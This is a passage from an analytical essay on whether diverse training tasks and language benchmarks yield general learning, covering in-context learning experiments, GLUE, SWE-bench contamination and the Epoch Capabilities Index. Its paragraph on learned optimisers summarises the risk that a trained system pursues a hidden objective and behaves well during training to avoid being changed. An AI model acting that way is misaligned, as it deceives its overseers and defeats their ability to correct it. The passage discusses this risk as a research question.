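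This is better evidence for the selection claim than DiscoRL's results, because this transformer was free to memorise, whereas DiscoRL's designers had restricted what its learning rule could receive. But it has the same limitation as AutoML-Zero's experiment with teachers. All 8,192 tasks are of one kind, since a single method of learning from labelled pictures handles them all.

More tasks also made the general solution harder to find. Training often hit a plateau, which lasted about 35,000 steps in one case, before the error suddenly fell. The plateau grew longer as the number of tasks increased, and with too many tasks the network was still stuck when training ended at 50,000 steps. Kirsch and colleagues shortened the plateau by training on more sequences at once. They eliminated it by using the same label order in part of each batch, which gave the network something easy to memorise first.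 Broad coverage can therefore make the search condition harder to meet, at least until someone adjusts the training.

### Two predictors for one problem

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) chose a simpler problem in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, for which they could calculate the best possible predictions. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. Each example has eight random inputs, x, and an output, y. To produce y, each input is multiplied by the matching number in w, and the results are added together with random noise. The transformer sees up to 16 examples from one task and predicts each output. It trains on M different tasks, and the researchers then test it on new ones.

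The best predictor for the training tasks assumes that w must be one of the M lists it already knows. Its estimate is a weighted average of them:

ŵ = Σ pᵢ · wᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

Eᵢ is the total squared error that the known list wᵢ would make on the examples so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise. This is the memorising predictor, which uses the examples only to identify a known task, as in the second of Kirsch's phases.

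The best predictor for all tasks is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that ignores the list of training tasks:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X contains the inputs of all the examples so far, y contains their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. With one input per example, the formula reduces to Σxy / (Σx² + σ²).

For example, suppose that w is a single number, the training tasks are w = 1 and w = 3, and σ² is 0.25. Every example has x = 1, and the noise happens to be zero. The two predictors then give these estimates:

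| | True w = 1 (training task) | True w = 5 (new task) |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising, 1 example | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Ridge, 1 example | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| Memorising, 10 examples | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Ridge, 10 examples | 0.98 | 4.88 |

The memorising predictor is almost right about the known task after one example, but it can never give an estimate above 3. Ridge regression starts less accurate on the known task but gets close to the right answer on both the known and the unfamiliar task.

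With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's error closely matched the memorising predictor's. As the number of tasks grew, its error moved gradually towards that of ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues located a threshold in the number of tasks by training the network on more sequences from the same tasks. The extra training made the network's predictions more like the memorising predictor's below the threshold and more like ridge regression's above it. For their standard network, the threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks.

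The threshold roughly doubled each time the researchers doubled the length of w, from 8 numbers to 16 and then 32. The range of possible tasks grows exponentially with the length of w, so the network was not simply covering that range with memorised cases. The transformer also did better on new tasks than a version of the memorising predictor that treats each known task as a cloud of similar ones, so it was not using a blurred memory of its training tasks either.

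For any finite number of training tasks, the memorising predictor has the lowest possible training error. The networks that learned to solve new tasks therefore had more training error than the minimum. This is a problem for the selection claim, because a search that optimised the training score perfectly would have chosen the memorising predictor. Something other than the training score, such as the network's structure or the course of training, must have favoured the general solution.

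Thresholds also vary between set-ups. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) discusses an earlier theoretical result on regression in which the switch occurs once there are more training tasks than numbers in w. The paper finds the same transition when the training tasks have some structure, regardless of which tasks the test uses. In the experiments by Raventós and colleagues, the switch took roughly 2,000 tasks for each number in w. We therefore can't treat a figure such as 8,192 as the number of tasks that general learning requires.

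### Whether the general solution lasts

Later experiments were less favourable to long training. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on regression, on a classification problem, and on predicting the colours of balls drawn from urns. With a moderate number of tasks, the networks first behaved like the general predictor and later like the memorising one, a pattern researchers call transient generalisation.

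Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the claim that extra training above the threshold only brings a network closer to ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues had focused on the distance to ridge regression. Wurgaft's group measured the distance to the memorising predictor as well, and found that some networks above the threshold were approaching both, but the memorising predictor faster. They think every network they examined would probably end up memorising, although this might take an extremely long time.

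*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) supports the same order of events with a theoretical analysis of a model that learns from documents, each generated from one of D topics. With enough topics, the in-context solution appears first, but a specialised solution eventually replaces it. The more topics there are, the longer the in-context solution lasts. The specialised solution's excess error is approximately DK / (2NT), where DK is the number of parameters in the process that generates the documents and NT is the number of training tokens (pieces of text). Doubling the number of topics therefore doubles the training text needed for the same accuracy.

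It is still unclear whether enough tasks can prevent memorisation altogether. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes that they can, with a critical number of about 7,000 tasks in its set-up. Below that number, the time until the network memorises grows roughly as 1 / (7,000 − K)², where K is the number of tasks, so going from 5,000 tasks to 6,000 would quadruple it. The theory of Wurgaft and colleagues also allows this time to approach infinity if there are so many tasks that both predictors give nearly the same answers. In practice, a very long delay would look the same as a permanent one.

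Training error alone does not show whether a model is memorising or learning. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the training error falls steadily however many tasks there are, but the test error rises during training when there are few tasks and falls when there are many.

### Capacity, speed and simplicity

The obvious explanation for the switch, and the one given in the original argument from breadth, is that the network runs out of room to store a separate solution for each task.

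Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Raventós and colleagues also trained a smaller transformer, whose threshold lay between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Their standard network has roughly eight times as many weights and a threshold about eight times as high. However, making the standard network wider did not raise the threshold further. The experiments of Kirsch and colleagues fit the explanation even less well, because the larger networks were the ones that learned to solve new tasks.

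Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, tested the capacity explanation in a one-layer transformer. They made a list of K items, each consisting of 63 random numbers and a label of +1 or −1. The network received 100 labelled items from the list, followed by an unlabelled copy of one of them, and had to supply the missing label. It could remember the label from training, or it could find the matching item in its input and copy that item's label. The switch from remembering to copying occurred when K was about 10,000.

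They explain this as a race. In their simplified model of the network, one part memorises labels, another part copies them, and the network adds the two outputs. Both parts learn by reducing the same error. If the memorising part removes nearly all of the error first, too little remains to train the copying part. Once copying works, memorising slows drastically for the same reason.

The time needed to memorise a list of K items grows as about K^0.7, so a list ten times as long takes about five times as long to memorise. The time needed to learn copying grows in proportion to N, the number of items in the input. Setting the two times equal gives a threshold list length that grows as N^(1/0.7), or about N^1.43. Nguyen and Reddy measured an exponent of 1.41 in the full transformer. They also estimated that the memorising part could eventually have stored every list they tried, from 500 to 50,000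 items, so a lack of capacity could not have caused the switch.

Chance matters close to the threshold, where Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks that differed only in their random starting weights and data. Some learned to copy fairly quickly and others never did, with few cases in between. Two searches with the same tasks and objective can therefore find different kinds of solution.

Nguyen and Reddy's model covers copying a label from a matching item, a much simpler skill than learning to classify unfamiliar pictures. They do not rule out that capacity matters in other networks.

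Wurgaft and colleagues instead explain the switch as a trade-off between error and complexity. Their formula, slightly simplified, is

η = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − C

N is now the amount of training. ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average error on the training tasks is than the general predictor's, and C measures how much more complex the memorising predictor is. The constants γ and α describe how efficiently the network learns from data. The network behaves more like the general predictor when η is negative and more like the memorising one when η is positive.

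Early in training, C is larger than the ΔL term, so the general predictor has the advantage. The ΔL term grows with training, and once it exceeds C, the memorising predictor has the advantage. With the invented values γ = 1, α = 0.5, ΔL = 0.1 and C = 20, the switch comes when 0.1 · √N = 20, after 40,000 training steps. If adding tasks doubles C to 40, the switch comes after 160,000 steps. Adding tasks also delays the switch by reducing ΔL, because the memorised tasks come to resemble the full range of possible tasks.

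The researchers estimated each predictor's complexity by compressing its code and any data it needs, then taking the size of the smallest file. The memorising predictor needs a list of all the training tasks, so its file grows with their number. C depends on the difference between the two sizes after each is raised to the power β. With only α, β and γ fitted to the networks' behaviour, the formula predicted their outputs very well, accounting for an average of 97% of the variation in the regression experiments.

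The close fit does not prove that the networks prefer short programs, because C would also fit well if complex solutions took longer to learn, as Nguyen and Reddy propose. The file sizes were also not a good guide in three of the classification experiments, where the researchers had to multiply the size of the general predictor's code by five to get a good match.

The race and trade-off accounts are largely compatible, and Gautam Reddy co-wrote both papers. Nguyen and Reddy describe how two parts of a small network compete, while Wurgaft and colleagues describe which solution has the advantage at each point in training, without looking inside the network. In both accounts, more tasks slow memorisation and give the general solution time to develop. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* provides some evidence that memorisation and the general solution develop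 through separate processes. One change to training sped up memorisation when there were few tasks but did not affect how fast the general solution developed when there were many. Another delayed the general solution without affecting memorisation.

The two accounts differ about what happens later. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, copying fades only if training includes a penalty that shrinks the weights responsible for it. Wurgaft and colleagues expect the transformer to end up memorising whenever that gives a lower training error, with or without such a penalty.

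A strict capacity limit is harder to reconcile with this evidence, but network size still matters. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorised more, the opposite of what happened in Kirsch's experiments. One likely reason is that size helps with both memorising and learning. Learning to classify new pictures requires retaining a lot of information from the examples. When Kirsch and colleagues compared several types of network, how much information each could carry forward while reading predicted its success better than its number of weights did. Regression with eight numbers requires much less memory, so extra size may mainly help the network memorise.

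### Weight penalties and description length

Llopart and Schmidhuber wanted to penalise long programs. None of these experiments did that. Wurgaft and colleagues calculated complexity, but only after training. The nearest equivalent to such a penalty is weight decay, a common technique that penalises large weights. In its simplest form, it adds λ · Σw² to the training error, where the sum is over all the network's weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

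Raventós and colleagues varied weight decay by a factor of 1,000. Stronger decay consistently lowered the number of tasks at which the networks switched to the general solution, but it also made them less accurate. This is some evidence that penalising large weights helps. But the switch does not require a strong penalty, because Nguyen and Reddy's networks made it with a weight decay of only 10⁻¹⁰.

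Weight decay is also a poor substitute for description length. A thousand weights that all equal 1 have a short description, but they add 1,000λ to the penalty. A weight of 0.01734921 adds almost nothing, even though it takes many digits to write down. A network could therefore store a large amount of task-specific information in small, precise weights while adding little to the penalty.

A direct test would train the same network on the same tasks, once with a penalty on bits and once with weight decay, and compare the thresholds. If the selection claim is right about the role of length, penalising bits should lower the threshold more than weight decay does for the same loss of accuracy. Training with a penalty on bits would be difficult, because gradient descent relies on smooth changes and the number of bits changes in jumps.

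### How different the tasks are

The experiments so far varied the number of tasks but drew them all from the same distribution. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) also varied how much the tasks differed. The tasks were again regression problems, each defined by a list of ten numbers. All the lists had the same magnitude, so the tasks can be pictured as points on a sphere in ten-dimensional space.

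The transformer trained only on tasks within a set angle of one point, the pole. An angle of 15° allows only very similar tasks, 90° covers half the sphere and 180° covers all of it. The researchers then tested the transformer on tasks from every part of the sphere, including some almost directly opposite the pole.

With narrow angles, the network could learn new tasks from the part of the sphere it had trained on, but it did badly elsewhere. At about 120°, it began to do equally well over the whole sphere. With noisy examples, this change came at about 135°. Similar transitions occurred in a classification problem and in nonlinear regression, though in one version of the nonlinear problem the transition came at about 60°.

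The result is impressive because the best possible predictor for the training tasks could not have achieved it. That predictor assigns zero probability to every task beyond the training angle, so for a task on the far side it can at best choose the nearest task within that angle. As in the experiments by Raventós and colleagues, the transformer generalised because it did not match the ideal solution to its training problem.

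But the untrained region was small. In ten dimensions, an angle of 120° covers about 94% of the sphere. In three dimensions it covers only 75%, yet Goddard and colleagues found the transition at about the same angle, so the share of the sphere covered cannot be the whole explanation. Networks with two, three and ten layers also had the same transition, which gives little support to an explanation based on network capacity.

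The researchers then trained 480 networks, varying both the angle and the number of tasks, which ranged from 4 to 2,048. Networks trained on few tasks memorised them. Those trained on many similar tasks could learn new tasks of the same sort, but only those trained on many varied tasks could learn tasks from the whole sphere. Networks trained on a small number of tasks spread over a wide angle could not learn even new tasks within that angle.

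These results help clarify the coverage condition, because they show that training on many similar tasks can produce a real learning procedure that works only for tasks like them. A test drawn from the same narrow range would not reveal this limit. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) defines diversity differently and reaches a similar conclusion, showing that sufficiently diverse training lets a model handle tasks that had zero probability in training. Diversity can also speed up training, because the model first learns what the tasks have in common and then learns their differences faster.

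Generality can reduce performance on particular tasks. In Goddard's experiments, networks trained on a narrow range did better within it than ordinary least squares, a general-purpose method, when they had only a few examples. Their training had already narrowed down where the answer was likely to be. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) finds that the loss depends on the learner. It kept the total number of training prompts at 1.2 million while raising the number of tasks from 24 to 192, which left fewer prompts for each task. A learner with fixed internal features got better at new tasks but worse at its training tasks, while one that could adapt its features improved on new tasks with little loss on the old ones.

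Even the most general networks in these experiments had a narrow range. They could learn any linear function from examples, but nothing in their training required them to learn anything else. Goddard and colleagues cite other experiments in which transformers largely failed when the inputs came from a different distribution, when the relation between inputs and outputs changed, or when the new tasks were orthogonal to all the training tasks. They suggest that more varied training inputs might solve the first problem.

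### Learned optimisers

Hubinger and colleagues argue in *Risks from Learned Optimization* that diverse tasks and pressure for simplicity favour programs that search for their own answers. Such a program, or optimiser, judges possible answers by an internal objective. This matters for safety because training selects for good behaviour without checking the internal objective directly, so a network could do well in training while pursuing a different objective from the one its designers intended, as long as both called for the same behaviour there. On new tasks it might then competently pursue the wrong objective. A sufficiently capable system might even behave well during training to avoid being changed. The small transformers are at most a distant example of such an optimiser. Ridge regression can be calculated from a formula, without search, so a network that matches its predictions need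 not contain an optimiser. Some researchers have shown how a transformer could carry out gradient descent on the examples in its input, but Raventós and colleagues say more experiments are needed to establish whether trained transformers work this way. If they do, their internal objective is to fit those examples, which is far more limited than the objectives that worry Hubinger and colleagues.

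## Language benchmark suites: from GLUE to coding tests

In experiments with artificial tasks, researchers know exactly how many tasks a network trained on and how much they differed. They know neither when a network trains on ordinary text, but the results bear more directly on the language models people use. Until about 2018, most language systems did one job, such as deciding whether a film review was positive. A series of benchmark suites then encouraged researchers to look for a single model that could do many jobs, and a high score on such a suite became a common basis for claims of general ability.

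### How GLUE favoured shared knowledge

*GLUE*, or General Language Understanding Evaluation (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), combines nine existing English datasets into one suite. The tasks include judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether two questions mean the same thing and whether one sentence follows from another. The training sets range from 634 to 393,000 examples.

Wang and colleagues wanted GLUE to make it hard for a model to do well without sharing knowledge across tasks. They set no limit on model size and allowed entrants to use a separate network for each of the nine tasks. They expected separate networks to do poorly because the training sets were small. A network can't learn English from 634 examples, so it has to get most of what it needs elsewhere. GLUE therefore encourages sharing by limiting training data, whereas Llopart's plan limits model size. A very large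 model is at no disadvantage on GLUE if its knowledge carries over from one task to another.

GLUE's overall score is the plain average of its nine task scores. If a task has two measures, GLUE averages those first. The table uses this score to compare nine separate networks with a single network that shares its sentence-reading layers across tasks and has a small output stage for each. Both versions have the same design and use ELMo, an early method of pretraining on unlabelled text.

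| Task | Training examples | Separate networks | Shared network | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun reference (WNLI) | 634 | 65.1 | 65.1 | 0 |
| Entailment, small set (RTE) | 2,500 | 50.4 | 58.9 | +8.5 |
| News paraphrases (MRPC) | 3,700 | 74.5 | 81.2 | +6.7 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 7,000 | 54.0 | 73.3 | +19.3 |
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | 8,500 | 35.0 | 33.6 | −1.4 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 67,000 | 90.2 | 90.4 | +0.2 |
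| Question answering (QNLI) | 105,000 | 76.7 | 79.8 | +3.1 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 364,000 | 76.3 | 73.7 | −2.6 |
| Entailment, large set (MNLI) | 393,000 | 76.8 | 74.3 | −2.5 |
| Average | | 66.5 | 70.0 | +3.5 |

Sharing helped most on three of the tasks with little data and slightly hurt the two with the most data, consistent with the designers' reasoning. But about 60% of the gain in the average came from the sentence similarity task alone. The gain also depended on the network, and with the simplest design, sharing raised the average only from 63.9 to 64.2. The pronoun task had the smallest training set, but it didn't affect the comparison because no model did better on it than always giving the more common answer.

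### GPT-2 and the tasks in web text

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) introduced OpenAI's GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They called the systems of the time "narrow experts rather than competent generalists" and suspected that training on one task in one domain was a major cause. They thought progress would probably require training and testing on a wide range of tasks and domains, and cited GLUE as an early attempt to study this.

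Nine tasks were far too few for the training half of that plan. When a system is learning to handle tasks in general, each dataset and its goal count as a single example, as in Baxter's theory. Machine learning usually needs hundreds or thousands of examples to generalise well, and the two most ambitious projects until then had used 10 and 17. Radford and colleagues doubted that people could build enough datasets by hand, so they looked for tasks that already existed in ordinary writing.

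A web page that quotes a French sentence and then translates it contains an example of translation, though nobody has labelled it as one. A model that predicts the next word will predict the English sentence better if it has learned to translate. The researchers therefore expected a large enough model to pick up many tasks just by predicting varied text. They collected about 8 million pages (40 GB) linked from Reddit posts with at least three "karma" points, and avoided choosing pages that resembled a particular test.

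GPT-2 answered questions about passages in CoQA, a set of conversations, without training on its 127,000 examples. It matched or beat three of the four baseline systems but did worse than the best one. This is fairly good evidence that a model can learn a task from broad text without being trained specifically for it.

### How quickly models passed the human baselines

*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that in early July 2019, about 15 months after GLUE appeared, the leading model scored 88.4 on it, compared with an estimated 87.1 for people without special expertise. Models had passed people on only four of the nine tasks. On a separate set of sentence pairs that experts had written to test particular points of language and logic, models scored 0.42 and people 0.80.

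A single task could decide the comparison with people. Models had made no real progress on the pronoun task for over a year, until researchers found a way to generate extra training data and the best accuracy rose from 65.1% to 90.4%. A gain that large on one of nine tasks adds 2.8 points to the average, more than twice the model's lead over people.

SuperGLUE replaced GLUE with eight harder tasks. Its designers received about 30 proposals and dropped tasks that were too hard for untrained people or too easy for BERT, a pretrained model from Google. This selection partly explains the large initial gap between the human estimate of 89.8 and the best baseline's score of 71.5. The designers expected the gap to be hard to close, but models from Microsoft and Google had passed the human estimate by January 2021.

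Later suites covered much more. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), from 2020, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. BIG-bench, from 2022, has more than 200 tasks contributed by hundreds of researchers. Both can test a model that has not been trained on the particular task and sees at most a few examples in its prompt. However, MMLU's subjects differ mainly in the knowledge they require. All 57 use the same four-option format, so they may represent far fewer than 57 kinds of task.

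These scores describe models much weaker than those of 2026, and the suites no longer separate the leading systems. The kind of system that won is still of interest.

### What the suites selected

The winners on GLUE and SuperGLUE were pretrained models. A developer trained one large network on unlabelled text, then adapted it to each task with a little further training. SuperGLUE's rules did not require a system to share any weights between tasks, and the baseline used a separate copy of BERT for each one. At about 340 million weights per copy, the eight tasks took about 2.7 billion weights in total. Dreamer similarly used a separate network for each of 57 Atari games, but those networks started from random weights, while the copies of BERT all started from the same weights, pretrained on English text.

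GPT-2 and later models also dropped the separate copies for each task and used one set of weights for all of them. The prompt specifies the task, often with examples the model can learn from in context. A collection of separately built systems did not win. This outcome is close to what the suites' designers wanted, though it is less clear that the suites caused it.

The suites influenced which methods researchers kept, much as the Atari games influenced training recipes, while the pretraining text shaped the models' weights. In the GLUE experiments, sharing a network across the nine tasks added at most a few points. BERT scored 80.2, against 63.7 for the strongest baseline trained on each task separately with no pretraining beyond word vectors. BERT also had a newer design and more weights, so pretraining doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, the nine tasks probably did much less to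 make these models general than millions of pages of text did. If so, the history of GLUE is better evidence for the value of broad training than of broad benchmarks.

The suites met the penalty condition less well, because neither one's score took account of a model's size. Wang and colleagues credit the gains on GLUE partly to increasing model capacity, computing power and data. A developer who doubled a model's size to gain one point still moved up the leaderboard. Unlike GLUE, decaNLP, another suite from 2018, prohibited weights that served only one task, which acted as a rough penalty on task-specific solutions.

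The amount of training text may have limited memorisation instead. GPT-2's 1.5 billion weights take up about 3 GB at two bytes each, and its training text was 13 times as large. Dreamer's Atari networks, by contrast, were far larger than the games they played. GPT-2 could not store every page word for word, so it had to rely partly on patterns that many pages share. This limit is weak, because text compresses well and developers could build a bigger network. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, accuracy rose from 46% to 63% as the model grew from 117 million weights to 1.5 billion.

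*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) quotes critics who think that years of aiming at benchmarks have produced only "hugely overparameterized capability". The critics are right that nobody forced these models to be concise, but that doesn't mean the models only memorise. In Kirsch's experiments, the larger transformers were the ones that learned to solve new tasks.

### The museum of everything

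*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that no benchmark of this kind can measure general ability, even within one field such as language or vision. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

Raji and colleagues argue, in part, that any dataset is finite and comes from a particular context, while the ability it supposedly measures has no such limits. They also argue that to test a general mental ability, designers would have to choose tasks systematically or from a theory of that ability. Instead, they find that suites are "samples of convenience", built from whatever the designers could easily get.

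The suites' own papers support the second point. GLUE built all its main tasks from existing datasets that researchers already considered challenging and interesting. SuperGLUE required each task to have existing public training data, an automatic score and a suitable licence, and preferred tasks with a simple format. It excluded some writing tasks because automatic scores for them were unreliable. These are sensible practical rules, but they have little to do with what language understanding consists of.

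The finite number of tasks in a suite is a weaker objection. A poll of a thousand voters can estimate the views of millions, and Baxter proved that a finite number of tasks can be enough to generalise to new ones. But both require a random sample from a defined population, and the makers of these suites had neither, so the objection to how they selected tasks remains unanswered.

A defender can still say that it doesn't matter how people chose the tasks if the scores predict how models do on others. Testing that claim requires evidence, including how strongly scores on different benchmarks correlate. Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful, and that testing whether knowledge from one language task helps with another could measure a specific kind of generality. They object to calling the result general understanding. Even a score that predicts well at first can stop doing so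 once developers start to aim for it.

### What went wrong with SWE-bench

Developers can raise a score without a matching rise in ability. The test questions may be in the training data, which researchers call contamination, or the model may have practised the format of the test. Some questions may also be faulty, so that the best answer fails. Language modelling researchers have long worried about contamination. The GPT-2 researchers removed Wikipedia from their training data because many tests draw on it, but they still found *The Jungle Book* in both their training text and one of their tests.

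SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, has had all of these problems. Each task comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it was before the fix, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. Some tests check the fix, and others check that everything else still works. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability.

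OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentioned.
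- In 26, the tests checked for things the description had left out. In one case the original programmer had fixed three faults at once, and the description covered only one.
- The other seven had various problems.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks chosen because a model had trouble with them, so it is not the error rate for the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty tasks are still 16% of the 500. If all of them were impossible to solve honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, which would leave little room for a better programmer to beat the best reported score at the time, 80.9%.

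GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the Django project, needed a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Contamination and faulty tests reinforce each other here, because a model that remembers the original fix can meet a test's arbitrary demands, while a more capable model that has never seen the fix may write correct code and fail.

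OpenAI looked for contamination elsewhere by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task. All three models reproduced at least some original repairs or task descriptions in detail. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. These examples leave little doubt that the models had seen some of the answers. The report gives no contamination rates or corrected scores, so we can't tell how many points each model gained. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in how people compare these models.

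OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It then audited SWE-bench Pro too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, despite the weaker signs of contamination. According to the news site NeuronFeed, the audit covered the 731 public tasks, so about 220 would be faulty. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

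### Does training for one coding test help with others?

Even if the data were clean and the questions sound, a model could still benefit from practice on a benchmark's format. Solving a SWE-bench task requires programming, but also searching a project, using software tools, following a certain routine and presenting the change correctly. A model can improve its score by getting better at any of these.

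Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, tested whether such gains carry over. They built three new kinds of task from Django, the source of 46% of SWE-bench Verified. The model has to write a missing function from its description, complete a function from its first half, or use an error report to find and repair a broken function. Each kind has 359 test examples, which the researchers scored with Django's own tests. They also used 341 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of short, self-contained programming puzzles.

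They then took seven public models that other groups had trained on records of solving SWE-bench-style tasks. The table gives each model's change in percentage points from the model it was built on.

| Model | SWE-bench | Writing | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
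| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

All seven models gained at least 13 points on SWE-bench, but scores fell in 18 of the 28 comparisons on the other tasks. Six of the models got worse even at repair, which is the new task most like SWE-bench and uses code from that benchmark's most common project.

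Shibaev and colleagues conclude that the training did not improve coding ability in general. That seems right for these models, although six of the seven got slightly better at writing functions. Each gain is small enough to be chance, since every model had only one attempt per question, but a little transfer to that task is possible. Two models, SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands LM 32B, sometimes failed to follow the instructions, so their largest losses are partly due to losing the ability to answer in a new format.

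The researchers found the same pattern when they themselves trained two models, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, separately on each of the three Django tasks. All six trained models improved on their own task, by between 5 and 23 points, but scores fell in 13 of the 18 comparisons with other tasks. After the smaller model was trained on completion, its score for writing functions dropped from 52.9% to 19.8% because it had adapted too closely to the completion format.

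The study left an important gap by testing SWE-bench-trained models without tools in its main comparisons, although such models normally use tools over many steps. Skills such as searching a large project could have improved without affecting these results. The models are also small compared with the leading commercial systems, which are trained on far more varied material. Shibaev and colleagues accept that large differences between models usually hold across most coding tasks, and that a benchmark is least reliable for choosing between models with similar scores.

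These results fit Goddard and colleagues' finding that transformers trained on a narrow range of regression tasks did badly outside that range. Repairing faults in 12 Python projects is also a narrow target, so the selection claim doesn't predict that training for it would produce a general programmer. The results do count against the measurement claim for any single benchmark that developers have trained for, but they don't show what training on a much broader set of coding tasks would do.

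Some people reply that the field corrects itself because researchers replace a benchmark once its faults become known, as when SuperGLUE replaced GLUE and SWE-bench took over from tests of single functions. New tasks restore some of a suite's value, just as Llopart's search needs new games in each round, but Shibaev and colleagues answer that replacement is slow. Researchers raised concerns about leaked answers and weak tests in SWE-bench in 2024, and in August 2026 it was still the most popular benchmark for testing language models on software engineering.

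## One score from many benchmarks: what a common factor shows

Tables of language-model scores have many gaps because researchers seldom run old benchmarks on new models or new benchmarks on old ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index handles these gaps by assuming that a single number per model can account for its scores on every benchmark. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as a combination of 41 benchmarks on one "general capability" scale. Whether the index measures general capability depends on why scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together.

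### How the index works

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, gives the score of model m on benchmark b as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep. The blog post *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that such a benchmark separates models sharply, but only within a narrow range of capability. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions has a shallower slope and covers a wider range less precisely.

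The formula comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current version adds Bayesian statistics to estimate how uncertain each result is.

As a made-up example, suppose the fit gives an easy benchmark a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.1, and a hard benchmark a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2.

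| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Plain average | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | not tested | – | 140 |
| B | 88% | 50% | 69% | 150 |
| C | not tested | 88% | – | 160 |
| D | 50% | 88% | 69% | 157 |

Models A and C have no test in common, but B took both tests, so A and C can be compared through B. B is 10 points ahead of A on the easy benchmark, and C is 10 points ahead of B on the hard one, so C is 20 points ahead of A.

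Model D doesn't fit the formula. Its score on the easy benchmark implies a capability of 130, while its score on the hard one implies 160. The estimate with the smallest squared error is 157, which predicts 94% on the easy benchmark, where D scored 50%. D also ranks above B, although they have the same plain average, because the steeper benchmark has more influence on the estimate.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, trace differences like this to competing theories of capability. A plain average treats all questions as equally informative, while item response theory gives some questions more influence than others. Jo and Wilson argue that every benchmark score depends on a theory of capability, and that evaluators usually don't state theirs.

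The estimate also depends on which benchmarks are in the table. If there were five benchmarks like the easy one and D scored 50% on each, its best estimate would drop from 157 to 131. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that highly specialised models may get a low score despite being very capable in their own field. To show the effect of the selection, Epoch AI publishes indices for domains such as mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these indices use each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit, but re-estimate the models' capabilities from the chosen benchmarks alone.

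### The trend and its units

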